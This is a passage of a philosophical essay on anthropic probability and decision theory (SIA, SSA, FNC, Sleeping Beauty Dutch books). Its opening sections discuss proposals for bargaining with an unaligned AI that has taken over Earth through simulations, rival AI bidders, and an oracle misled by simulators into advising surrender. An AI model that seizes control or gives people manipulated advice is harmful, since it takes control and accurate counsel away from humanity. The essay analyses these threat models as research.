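Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a reward instead of punishment. If humanity builds an AI that shares its aims and spreads through the universe, he wants some people to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an unaligned AI takes over a simulated society, spares the humans and alters itself so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise it can expect at most a server to run on. It has to alter itself early, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is simulated.

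A real AI that spares the Earth gives up about one planet. With r = 10 and c = 1, a causal halfer complies when s, the probability that humans succeeded and are running the simulation, exceeds 1/11. If s is only 1 per cent, she refuses, but a thirder complies if there are at least ten copies. Matolcsi relies on the thirder's reasoning when he says humans who discover that their success was very unlikely should run more simulations to compensate.

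For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, this isn't exploitation. All its instances share that goal, so ten planets of paperclips for each of N copies add up to 10N planets, and a thirder complies exactly when the policy produces more paperclips on average.

Some critics commenting on Matolcsi's post object that only the resources on offer matter, not the number of simulations. The purchase model supports this if the AI is a thirder that values planets in proportion to their number. A million copies with ten planets each and one copy with ten million planets then give it the same reason to comply. Matolcsi agrees for an AI that maximises expected utility, but he prefers a million simulations because the AI may not reason that way, and a high probability of being simulated might persuade it. His choice is less effective against a halfer, who would accept the single huge offer if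 s were above one in ten million, but the million smaller ones only if s were above 1/11.

Sparing the Earth could also delay the AI's expansion into space, which might lose it far more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and thinks that people would offer up to about a ten-millionth to save their families. The offer is again ten times the loss. If the total offer is fixed, running more simulations doesn't help, and even a thirder needs s to be above 1/11 to spare the Earth.

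### Would anyone keep the promise?

Once humanity has survived, a buyer who reasons causally has no motive to reward a simulated AI as promised, because the reward can't affect what a real AI did in some other world. He has a reason to keep the promise only if he values keeping his word or reasons in some other way about distant agents.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post argues that nothing people do today would bind their descendants, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replies that an adult would probably honour a childhood vow that cost him a hundred-millionth of his wealth. The commenter answers that even that fraction would be a much bigger sacrifice for future utilitarians, who would use every resource for what they ultimately value.

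A larger promise can make up for this kind of doubt if the doubt stays fixed. Under SIA, if the AI thinks there is an even chance that the humans will keep the promise, doubling the total reward is enough. But a sensible agent's doubts should grow with the promise. If the agent gives a promise of N copies a probability of a/N, for some constant a, the expected number of copies is a however large N is, so the buyer gains nothing by promising more. If the probability falls faster than 1/N, promising more makes the offer worse.

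The buyer's limited wealth gives her a reason to doubt him. In the table, he needs to be able to spend $1.1 billion if s is one in a million. If she knows he has only $1 million, no believable promise will persuade her once s falls below about 0.11 per cent.

Nate Soares (So8res) had argued against hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and his comments on that post include a version of the wealth objection. Suppose humanity's success would have needed 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, a chance of about one in 4 × 10²². The survivors then couldn't buy even one star with everything they had from an AI that values matter in proportion to its quantity. He also warns that being 20 per cent confident of success isn't the same as expecting success in 20 per cent of the possible futures branching from now, because the outcome may be practically settled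 already, with people unsure which way.

The AI's own estimate of s is what matters, and an AI that has just taken over may be able to work out that humans never had a chance. Matolcsi doubts that the odds were so low. He also says the comparison should include successful civilisations roughly like ours, even those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago. Including them raises s, but critics in the discussion point out that those civilisations would have many other doomed populations to rescue, and so fewer resources for each.

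He also suggests making simulated AIs underestimate humanity's chances, so that a real AI couldn't trust its own low estimate, though he isn't sure this would be ethical. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes simulations in which the simulators remove evidence of the outside world even from mathematics and logic, and claims that Soares's objections don't apply to them.

### Rival bidders

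Other simulators may want the AI to do something else. Suppose a rival can run copies with probability s′, and gives a reward r′ to each of his N′ copies that refuses. A thirder then complies only if sNr exceeds s′N′r′ by enough to offset her expected loss in the case where she is real. A halfer compares sr with s′r′, so neither simulator can gain an advantage just by adding copies.

One commenter on Matolcsi's post thinks the AI itself would be the strongest rival. After taking over the universe, it could simulate younger versions of itself and reward them for ignoring humans. If it was much more likely to win than humanity, it could run far fewer copies than the humans would and still match their expected number. Matolcsi answers that the rewards would take most of the resources, and that an AI would have to offer more than people who value the Earth at much more than one planet. A simpler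 reply is that an AI that reasons causally would gain nothing by running the simulations, because its younger self would already have decided by the time it could run them. But the same difficulty undermines the humans' promise.

Competing offers can also come from unrelated AIs. Another commenter imagines one in another doomed world that offers to use its last two planets for paperclips if this AI uses its one planet for staples. An AI facing many such offers has no particular reason to favour the humans' offer. If it can't tell which simulators are more likely, the offers may roughly cancel, leaving it to decide based on the planet it already has.

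In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also from 2024, Matolcsi describes simulators who get what they want without compensating anyone. Humans ask an honest, superintelligent oracle whether they will be more satisfied in ten years if they fight some aliens or give in to them. The oracle reasons that distant civilisations can easily run millions of simulations of this moment, so it is probably in one. It also concludes that the simulators favour the aliens and will arrange what it sees to make giving in look better. It therefore predicts that the humans will be more satisfied if they give in, and they surrender territory in a war they would have won.

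He argues that the humans should have asked for an expected value instead of a probability. If the oracle is in a simulation that takes little compute, hardly anything depends on its answer, but if it is in the real world, whole regions of space do. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is running a million such simulations, and otherwise there is only the real oracle. A thirder is then 99.99 per cent sure that it is simulated. If nothing of value happens in the simulations, this credence shouldn't change its advice, since only the real outcomes matter. A narrow halfer would put the probability that it is simulated at 1 per cent, and so give a sensible forecast even when asked for a probability. But if the oracle believes that the simulators certainly exist elsewhere in the same universe, the halfer counts the simulated copies as the thirder does and makes the same bad forecast.

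## What do other anthropic rules recommend?

Philosophers have proposed other ways of assigning self-locating credences besides SIA and SSA, and one theory does without such credences. We can compare them all using a single predictor. With a probability of 1 per cent, he runs 1,000 simulations of the chooser, picks one at random and fills the opaque box according to its choice. Otherwise he fills the box without regard to her choice. A policy of one-boxing brings in $10,000 on average and gives up $1,000, for a net gain of $9,000. As before, a causal thirder puts q, her credence that she is simulated, at 91 per cent, so she expects to gain $818 by taking one box. A causal halfer with the narrow class puts q at 1 per cent and expects to lose $980 by taking one box, so she takes both.

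### Conditioning on everything you remember

In 2006 Neal rejected SSA and SIA as ad hoc and proposed full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) instead. Under FNC, you condition on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, but not on which person you are.

An example shows why the rule requires all your memories. Researchers recruit you for an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number being equally likely. Alone in a room, you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got that sequence, the probability of 20 subjects rises from 5 per cent to 6.9 per cent. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, your schooling and the rest of your memories. Such a person is so improbable that each extra subject adds almost the same small chance that one exists in the experiment. The probability of 20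 subjects is then 9.5 per cent, the same as if you reasoned that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit you.

In the predictor's game, let d be the chance that any one instance of the chooser has exactly her stream of experience. If he runs no simulations, the chance that somebody has that stream is d. If he runs N simulations and the instances vary independently, the chance that nobody has it is (1 − d)^(N + 1), so the chance that somebody does is

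1 − (1 − d)^(N + 1).

She multiplies each chance by the prior probability of the corresponding world. With d = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the chance is 0.633 if the predictor simulates and 0.001 if he doesn't, so FNC multiplies the odds that he simulates by about 633. SIA multiplies them by 1,001. As d shrinks, the FNC factor approaches N + 1, which is the SIA factor.

To see how d affects her choice, suppose the predictor puts every instance in the same bare room, where she tosses a coin b times before choosing. The instances differ only in their tosses, which are independent, so d is 1/2^b. The table divides the probability of each world evenly among the people in it who have her experiences.

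| Tosses so far | Factor in favour of simulations | q | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0% | −$980 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5% | −$851 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.2% | −$216 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.3% | $126 |
| 10 | 639 | 86.5% | $730 |
| 20 | 1,001 | 90.9% | $818 |

She starts as a halfer and is a thirder by the twentieth toss. At the seventh toss she changes her mind about the boxes, however the coins land, even though the coins have nothing to do with the predictor. She could have foreseen this change before the first toss, and she would reverse it if she later forgot the tosses.

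*Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* treats this as a defect in both FNC and SIA. Under either rule, you can be certain that your probability will move in a particular direction, whereas a well-behaved probability already accounts for any change you can foresee. An SIA user's probability changes when the predictor copies her, while an FNC user's changes gradually as the copies' experiences diverge.

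Neal would reply that no real room is bare enough to keep the copies' experiences identical. In his discussion of Sleeping Beauty, a fly crawls up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate and blood glucose also differ between the two days. She is then almost twice as likely to have exactly these experiences at some point if she wakes twice, so FNC gives heads a probability of 1/3. The same holds for simulations of a human chooser if the predictor adds random variation to represent what he couldn't measure. Her d is then tiny, and she takes one box.

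### When the copies are exact

Neal restricts his cosmological arguments to universes that are unlikely to contain several observers with identical memories. He distrusts thought experiments pushed to extremes, and he considers two identical awakenings arguably impossible in principle. But a perfect predictor creates identical observers on purpose, which would be easy if the participant were a program.

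Exact copies either all have her stream of experience or all lack it, so somebody is as likely to have it with 1,000 simulations as with none. FNC therefore leaves the probability that the predictor simulates at 1 per cent, which is also the world credence of narrow SSA. FNC uses no information about which person she is, so she can treat "the person with these memories is a simulation" as an ordinary claim about the world, and give it a probability, only if exactly one person has those memories. When 1,001 people have them, she needs a further rule, such as the even split, to get q.

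In 2026 Neal left open whether duplicate runs of an AI make "two conscious beings, or only one", and added in a footnote, "Does the answer matter for anything?" A causal reasoner's FNC credence about the predictor is 1 per cent either way, but the answer does affect what she should do. If each run is a separate mind, she splits her credence evenly and takes both boxes. If all the runs, including the real one, are a single mind, her one decision settles both the forecast and the real choice, so one-boxing is better by $9,000.

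Narrow SSA keeps the probability of simulation at 1 per cent even when the copies differ. To justify that, Neal suggests, a halfer would have to suppose that each person has a unique "essence" and knows her own, so that another thousand choosers would not make it more likely that someone with *her* essence exists. Neal finds such essences mystical and sees no reason to introduce them.

### Worlds first, then positions

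Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, supplies the kind of rule that FNC lacks. He calls it compartmentalised conditionalisation, and it has three steps:

1. Start from the credences you ought to have with no evidence at all, and set to zero every position that your evidence rules out.
2. Rescale the worlds that still contain at least one possible position, keeping the ratios between their priors.
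3. Divide each world's credence among its remaining positions, in proportion to their priors.

If the copies are exact, step 2 leaves the probability of simulation at 1 per cent, since neither kind of world disappears. Step 3 may divide that 1 per cent unevenly, but q can't exceed it. Even at q = 1 per cent, one-boxing costs her $980, so she takes both boxes whatever her priors about positions.

The rule and narrow SSA give different results if someone reliably tells her that she is the real chooser. Under the rule, her probability that the predictor simulates stays at 1 per cent, because the news eliminates positions but no worlds. Under narrow SSA, it would fall to 0.001 per cent, and she would offer odds of about 99,000 to 1 against something that happens in one game in a hundred. For the same reason, Meacham's Sleeping Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes and doesn't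 change it when she learns that it is Monday.

Meacham's case against the thirder is his "many brains" argument. If you give a tiny probability to the hypothesis that someone is constantly building brains in vats in exactly your state, then on the thirder's account your credence in it should keep growing towards 1. In the predictor's case, the hypothesis could be that he starts a new copy of the chooser every second and keeps all the copies in the same state as her. A thirder who first gave this a probability of one in a million would reach even odds within twelve days of deliberating, while under Meacham's rule the probability would stay at one in a million.

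The protection requires the copies to be exact. Suppose the predictor places his 1,000 simulations in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000, and gives the real chooser's room a random number from the same range whether or not he simulates. She sees the number 417. Someone was certain to see that number if he simulates, but the chance was one in a thousand if he doesn't. Step 2 therefore raises her probability that he simulates from 1 to 91 per cent, and she now takes one box. Any other number would have had the same effect.

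This is the coin-toss problem again, and it arises for the same reason. Step 2 has the same effect as conditioning on the existence of someone with her evidence, so Meacham's rule amounts to FNC with a way of dividing up each world. His answer of 1/2 for Sleeping Beauty holds only if her awakenings feel exactly alike. With Neal's fly on the wall, the answer would be close to 1/3. Meacham acknowledges that his account has counterintuitive consequences but considers them less bad than the thirder's.

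### Sampling moments instead of people

*Observation Selection Theory* sets out Bostrom's strengthened form of self-sampling, in which you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random one from its reference class. A man with severe amnesia who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another should always give probability 2/3 to being in the first. Time here is subjective, measured by the amount of thought and experience that takes place. A predictor who runs a simulation at ten times normal speed doesn't change q, because the simulated chooser has the same amount of experience in a tenth of the time.

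If we count moments, q depends on how long the simulation deliberates. Suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation, which deliberates for two subjective hours, that the real chooser takes one hour, and that neither can tell how long she has been thinking. Then q = 2/3. If the large prize is $750, a causal reasoner expects to gain 2/3 × $750 − 1/3 × $1,000 = $167 by one-boxing, even though a policy of one-boxing earns $250 less than a policy of two-boxing. She can avoid this mistake by counting only moments of choice, since the simulation and the real chooser have one each.

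*Observation Selection Theory* also allows different moments to use different reference classes. In one example, an incubator tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person with a black beard and another with a white beard, and on tails it creates only the black-bearded one. Each person spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light. If all the moments share a class, a person who sees that his beard is black gives heads a probability of 1/3, because moments of seeing a black beard make up a quarter of the total after heads and half after tails. If instead the moments in the dark form one class, and the moments of seeing a black beard and of seeing a white beard form two others, he gives heads 1/2 both in the dark and after seeing his black beard. This is because, on either result, all the moments in his current class have the same evidence.

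In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) develops a "hybrid" view of this kind, which he says only appears to violate the usual rule for updating. Neal reports that on this view Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. As before, the chooser facing exact copies takes both boxes if her reference class contains only moments she can't tell apart from her present one, and takes one box if it also contains the rest of her waking life.

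### Weighting by description length

Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith have both written about another approach, which uses the universal distribution from the theory of computation. Each computer program that outputs a description of your present experience contributes a weight of 1/2^L, where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Such a program might first generate a world and then pick out one position within it. Positions that take fewer bits to pick out get more weight.

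Suppose it takes e more bits to pick out a simulated chooser than the real one. Each simulation then has 1/2^e of the weight it would have under SIA, so the odds that the chooser is simulated are 10/2^e to 1. In this game she takes one box when those odds are better than even, which means e is 3 or less.

The size of e depends on how the program finds her. If it uses coordinates in space and time, a simulation may be as easy to locate as a person, so e is about zero and the result is the same as SIA's. If the program first finds the predictor's log and then reads off "simulation 417", it needs about ten bits for the number. All 1,000 simulations together then have roughly the weight of one person, and she takes both boxes. The lengths also depend on the programming language. A single character of ordinary text usually takes eight bits, so changing the language can easily alter the lengths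 by more than three bits.

The approach avoids SIA's problem with infinite expected numbers, because the weights of all the programs add up to no more than 1. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output, so a chooser could at best estimate her weights.

Here are the results for the four rules. The advantage is for a causal reasoner, and the FNC rows include an even split.

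| Rule | Detail that varies | q | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNC | Copies are exact | 1.0% | −$980 |
| FNC | d = 0.001 | 86.4% | $728 |
| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | Rooms look alike | 1.0% | −$980 |
| Compartmentalised conditionalisation | Rooms are numbered | 90.9% | $819 |
| Observer-moments | Class holds only indistinguishable moments | 1.0% | −$980 |
| Observer-moments | Class holds all her waking hours | 90.9% | $817 |
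| Description length | Simulations are as easy to locate | 90.9% | $818 |
| Description length | Simulations take ten more bits | 1.0% | −$981 |

None of these details changes the money at stake or the chance that the predictor simulates her, and one-boxing is the better policy in every row.

### Choosing without self-locating credences

Armstrong proposes that an agent stop asking which copy she is. His anthropic decision theory uses only the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's preferences, and what she knows about how the copies' decisions are linked.

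He starts with Sleeping Beauty. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants money only for some cause that all her awakenings share. On Sunday she can calculate that a policy of paying £x per coupon loses £x after heads and gains £2(1 − x) after tails, because she buys twice. The average gain is £(1 − 3x/2), so she should buy at any price below £2/3. A thirder would bet the same way, though Beauty gave tails a probability of 1/2 throughout. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her awakenings, the second purchase adds nothing to the average, so her limit is £1/2, the same as a halfer's.

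So differences in what the copies value can replace differences in credence. Armstrong applies this to the presumptuous philosopher. A philosopher who cares equally about all his counterparts will bet at a trillion trillion to one that the universe is the larger one, because so many others would win along with him. A selfish one will bet at even odds. *Against Self-Location* similarly argues that beliefs purely about one's own location encode practical goals.

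To extend the method beyond exact copies, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on two agents' possible joint decisions. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both agents believe it. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming for identical twins in a prisoner's dilemma, since both then cooperate. "We will decide differently" isn't, because twins who believed it would reason alike and make the same choice. An agent who follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would also accept it, and then picks the act with the highest expected utility given the linking.

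In the predictor case, linking means that every instance chooses alike. The agent still assigns a 1% probability to the predictor running simulations, so one-boxing is worth 1% × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $9,000 more than two-boxing. The number of simulations doesn't change this result, and neither do numbered rooms or coin tosses, provided the instances still decide alike.

The linking also helps Armstrong's agent avoid a losing policy that a thirder using SIA could choose. In the earlier case of 1,000 rarely run simulations that must all one-box, a thirder could settle on one-boxing even though the policy gained $100 on average and cost $1,000. Armstrong's agent compares those two sums and takes both boxes. She also has an answer when the expected number of simulations is infinite, because she never divides by that number.

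The problem is harder when copies differ slightly. In Armstrong's example, each awakening has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value. The two awakenings can link their decisions when the price is below 67 pence or above 72 pence, but not in between, because believing that they must agree wouldn't make them agree. Agents with different interests must also settle how to divide the gains from cooperating. Armstrong assumes that they have some agreed method and doesn't pursue the problem further.

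Armstrong's agent is not a causal reasoner at the moment of choice. A causal reasoner may count only the part of the $9,000 that her own act brings about, and whichever instance she is, she doesn't cause the other 1,000 decisions. Armstrong accepts this. He says that his theory resembles EDT more than CDT, though it has separate foundations, and that a causal reasoner would turn down a device that bound her to cooperate with others who had it. The theory also recommends cooperating with a distant twin who would do the same, even when neither could be a simulation of the other.

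A causal reasoner has reason to adopt the linking before the predictor scans her, as she does with any disposition to one-box, because adopting it then causes her to gain $9,000. She no longer has that reason if she first hears of the theory once the boxes are in front of her. Armstrong points out that CDT can itself be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will maximise as if the two decisions were independent. Two causal reasoners who believe this of each other will be right, and both will defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

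## May a reasoner pick beliefs for the choices they produce?

A causal reasoner who uses SIA never has a reason to abandon the best policy. That may make her want SIA to be true, but it isn't obviously evidence for it. If she thinks there is a 91 per cent chance that she is a simulation, she is making a claim about her situation, and people usually expect such claims to be based on evidence. Yet philosophers have argued about Sleeping Beauty largely by asking which beliefs would make her lose money.

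### Bets that Beauty is sure to lose

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for $15 that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for $10 that pays $20 if it landed heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | −$15 | +$15 |
| Monday's ticket | +$10 | −$10 |
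| Tuesday's ticket | not offered | −$10 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

A halfer thinks every ticket is fairly priced, so a tiny discount would get her to buy them all. When a thirder wakes, she values the ticket at 1/3 × $20 = $6.67 and won't pay $10 for it.

Hitchcock's Dutch book works only against a causal halfer. An evidential halfer expects to buy on both days after tails or on neither, so she sees buying as an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $20, and refuses. Frank Arntzenius noticed in 2002 that evidential reasoners would calculate this way, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust used the point against Hitchcock's argument in 2008.

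Briggs constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders instead. In one version, Beauty's Sunday bet wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, and each waking bet loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. An evidential thirder expects to win twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19 = $1.67 and accepts it. She ends up $2 poorer however the coin lands. A causal thirder counts only one win and refuses the waking bet. An evidential halfer also refuses it. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, concluded that causal theorists should favour thirding and evidential theorists halfing, the same pairings as in the predictor's game.

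The proof behind this pairing assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, dropped that assumption. In his version she always wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. Another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's, so that black follows white and white follows black. The bookmaker offers two kinds of ticket:

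- on Sunday, a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin says "grey"
- in every white or black room, a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if it says "opposite".

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. It may be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders both give each possibility 1/3, because in all three cases she wakes twice and sees white once, so "Opposite" has probability 2/3. A causal reasoner values the ticket at 2/3 × $33 = $22 and refuses to pay $24.

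An evidential reasoner thinks that if she buys in a white room, she would buy in a black one too. She then gains $9 twice if the coin lands "opposite" and loses $24 if it lands "grey", so she expects to gain 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. She therefore buys in a white room, and in a black room for the same reason. If the coin lands "grey", she wins $22 on Sunday's ticket and loses $24 on the other. If it lands "opposite", she loses $20 and wins $18. Either way she loses $2 overall, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

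According to Conitzer, her mistake is a kind of selection bias. Buying in a black room loses money only when a black Monday is followed by a grey Tuesday, and seeing white rules that case out. Every black-room purchase she still considers possible therefore makes money.

An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about what she would choose in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim treat someone on her left kindly, we also expect her to treat people on her right kindly, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. He adds that Beauty might have had a neurological examination showing that colour doesn't influence her decisions. Even 99 per cent confidence that she would choose alike in both rooms is enough for the Dutch book to work.

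A halfer could also avoid this problem by leaving grey-room awakenings out of her reference class. In a white room she would then give "grey" a probability of 1/2, expect to lose $3 by buying, and refuse. But Conitzer doubts that anyone could justify this class without mentioning the bets, and if the bets are the justification, Beauty's probability that the coin landed "grey" depends on which rooms the bookmaker visits.

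Of the four pairings, only CDT with SIA avoids all three books. There is also a book against thirders, but it is unfair because the bookmaker has to know what day it is, and Beauty doesn't. He sells a $15 ticket on Sunday that pays $30 on heads, and a $20 ticket on Monday that pays $30 on tails. A thirder who buys both loses $5 for certain. To sell the second ticket only once, the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. If he also sold it on Tuesday, Beauty would make $5 on tails. If she knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from his offer and would refuse it.

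### What a sure loss proves

A causal halfer can reply that Hitchcock's Dutch book is just another version of Newcomb's problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* makes this argument about a game that pairs each player with someone who reasons as she does. Causal reasoners lose $5 each, while evidential reasoners gain $5 on average. But with the same partner, a causal reasoner would have expected to lose $15 if she had acted differently. Her choice was the best available, and she loses because of her partner.

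The same defence applies to Hitchcock's book. Suppose a causal halfer refuses today's ticket but would buy on the other day. By her own credences she still loses $5 on average, so refusing gains her nothing. A causal thirder in the same position thinks refusing saves her $3.33. So whether the halfer has made the best of a bad situation depends on the credence the book was meant to test. The defence protects CDT from a charge of irrationality, but it doesn't support halfing.

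False beliefs can also be profitable. In the Three Awakenings game, a causal Beauty who can't randomise always presses Right and gets $100, although always pressing Left would get her $200. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* adds a coin with a 99 per cent chance of landing heads. On heads she plays that game, and on tails she gets $100 for each Left. She wakes three times either way, so everybody agrees that she should be 99 per cent confident of heads. With that credence she presses Right and averages $99. If she were instead 99 per cent confident of tails, she would press Left and average $201. Nobody would call that credence correct, even though it produces the best policy.

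Conitzer attributes this to the need for Beauty's awakenings to coordinate, which doesn't arise in additive problems. He thinks the causal thirder's success in additive problems counts somewhat in favour of thirding but doesn't settle the matter, because a halfer may say that once she is awake, she no longer cares about maximising her expected winnings as judged on Sunday. He considers a cleaner test in which Beauty gets her winnings at once, in chocolate, and cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes. Her bets would then depend only on her beliefs about the present. But he suspects we would learn little from such a restricted case that we couldn't learn without bets.

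Briggs distinguishes sure losses that reveal inconsistent beliefs from those that reveal "self-doubt", or distrust of one's own future opinions. Beauty expects to lose a memory, which gives her good reason not to adopt her future credence now. A conflict between her Sunday bets and her waking bets therefore needn't mean that either set of beliefs was unreasonable.

One could try to avoid bets by asking which credence is most accurate. Suppose Beauty incurs a penalty equal to the square of her error each time she wakes. If her credence in heads is x, the penalty is (1 − x)² after heads and x² after tails. The expected total over all her awakenings is (1 − x)²/2 + x², which is smallest at x = 1/3. Averaging the penalties within each world instead gives (1 − x)²/2 + x²/2, which is smallest at x = 1/2. So the original disagreement becomes one about whether to total or average the penalties. Briggs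 used scoring rules as well as bets to argue that the answer depends on one's decision theory.

### Should beliefs answer to evidence alone?

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects this approach in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He defends evidential reasoners who use SIA, or SSA with a reference class of all observer-moments, although they are vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book or a similar one. He calls his target "pragmatism", the view that you should hold an anthropic rule only if you act on it and your actions pass tests such as avoiding Dutch books, and that nothing else counts in a rule's favour.

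Pragmatism can lead to beliefs that ordinary reasoning would reject. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Paul Christiano. You give a mathematical statement even odds, and then a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time shows that it is true. You should surely bet at 99 to 1. Now imagine 100 copies of you, each with a calculator. If the statement is true, about 99 copies see "true", and if it is false, about one does. An evidential reasoner who first updates to 99 per cent and then counts 99 winners against one loser will accept bets at 9,801 to 1. Christiano concludes that she shouldn't update, because counting the copies already gives her the right odds. She then bets sensibly, but officially she still gives the statement 50 per cent after seeing the answer.

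DiGiovanni replies to the sure loss in Briggs's Dutch book by asking what Beauty can still choose. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she has no evidence from waking to update on, so she commits to taking Sunday's bet and refusing the others. If she can't, the coin has already landed by the time she wakes, and she believes it probably landed tails. She then has no reason to refuse a bet she thinks is good in order to benefit a world that doesn't exist. A critic will say that a belief is useless if she would bind herself to ignore it. He answers that she uses it whenever she still has a decision to make.

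This is consistent, but a Beauty who can't commit herself in advance can foresee on Sunday that she will lose $2. Refusing Sunday's bet wouldn't help, because the waking bets alone would cost her $3.50 on average.

His epistemic case is stronger. If the right credence is whatever makes her act well, it depends on her decision theory, and hardly anyone is certain which decision theory is correct. It also depends on whom she cares about. He adapts an example in which ten people close their eyes and God tosses a coin. On heads, one of them at random gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Each person in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays a prize on heads and costs $1 on tails. Judged in advance, the deal is worth taking only if the prize exceeds $10.

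Suppose that the ten all reason evidentially and choose alike. If they care equally about everyone's money, narrow SSA gives them the right threshold of $10, because an even chance of the prize has to outweigh an even chance of ten people losing $1 each. If each cares only about her own money, narrow SSA makes her accept any prize above $1. She reaches the $10 threshold only with SIA, which gives odds of 10 to 1 on tails. So on the pragmatist's standard, a person in a red jacket should change her credence in tails if she comes to care equally about everyone's money.

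Joe Carlsmith makes a similar complaint in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes. He says people who want to bet a certain way could simply bet that way, and he finds "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing" an unattractive solution. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post instead concludes that if two plausible theories fit together only when someone contorts her beliefs, at least one of the theories is probably wrong. Another commenter points out that agents who can modify themselves will mostly choose to stop updating in this way, and wonders how the rule could be correct if so few agents would use it. DiGiovanni answers that those agents, unlike him, are bound by choices their predecessors made.

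DiGiovanni compares SIA and SSA on purely epistemic grounds, by asking how likely you were to exist given a particular world. If you were more likely to exist the more observers there were, SIA follows. If you were bound to exist as long as the world had the right conditions, a form of SSA follows. He slightly prefers SSA with the broad reference class. That would suit a causal reasoner nearly as well as SIA, but his reasons for preferring it don't depend on CDT.

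Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, also avoids bets. He argues against followers of David Lewis, who held that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday. In Ackermans's version, Beauty dreams, and while dreaming she gives heads 1/2. She then learns that she has been woken, which was more likely after tails. Suppose she dreams on both days however the coin lands, and thinks all four combinations of coin and day equally likely. Being woken rules out heads on Tuesday, and heads is one of the three combinations that remain, so its probability is 1/3. Ackermans claims that principles Lewis's followers already accept are enough to bring heads below 1/2, and that he needs two further assumptions to reach 1/3. A halfer who rejects the argument would have to explain why waking from a dream should count as evidence when waking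 from dreamless sleep doesn't.

Even this kind of argument may depend on decision theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats an updating rule as something Beauty hypothetically chooses. If the coin landed tails, she can be confident that she adopts the same rule on both days. Whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3 may then depend on whether we evaluate that choice by causal or evidential decision theory.

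### Two tests without a predictor

If beliefs should rest on evidence rather than on the choices they produce, the principles have to be plausible even in cases without a predictor. SIA's worst case is the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, the philosopher compares a theory with about ten trillion intelligent species to one with about ten, and favours the first by a trillion to one. Even if an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong supported the second theory, the odds would still be a million to one in favour of the first. The philosopher should therefore find it more likely that the experimenters committed fraud than that the second theory is true.

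SIA's usefulness to a causal reasoner doesn't make this easier to believe. As Armstrong showed, someone who cares about all her counterparts may have good reason to *bet* at such odds, but a physicist can't use the bet's payoff across many copies as evidence for which theory is true.

Neal's reply distinguishes two cases. In the first, the theories agree about the size of the universe, but one makes life more common. If one of Neal's companions had watched our planet since before life began, seeing a species evolve there would give her ordinary evidence for the theory that made this a trillion times more likely. We should agree with her, so SIA only gives us the conclusion that she reaches without it.

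If the theories make life equally common but one describes a larger universe, this companion learns nothing from seeing us evolve. Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows in this case. This is a weaker defence, because it removes a reason to reject SIA but gives no reason to accept it.

The predictor's game resembles the first case if the friends were already waiting by their telephones. If the predictor instead creates a new friend along with every simulated chooser, the game resembles the second case, because every friend gets a call and getting one seems to be no evidence. Neal's better argument covers only the first arrangement.

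SSA's worst case is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie developed and credited to the physicist Brandon Carter. You are roughly the 60 billionth human being. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that only 200 billion people will ever live, and a 99 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. With a reference class of all humans, your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely on the smaller total. The odds of early extinction rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of 91 per cent, even though you have learned nothing about asteroids, wars or diseases.

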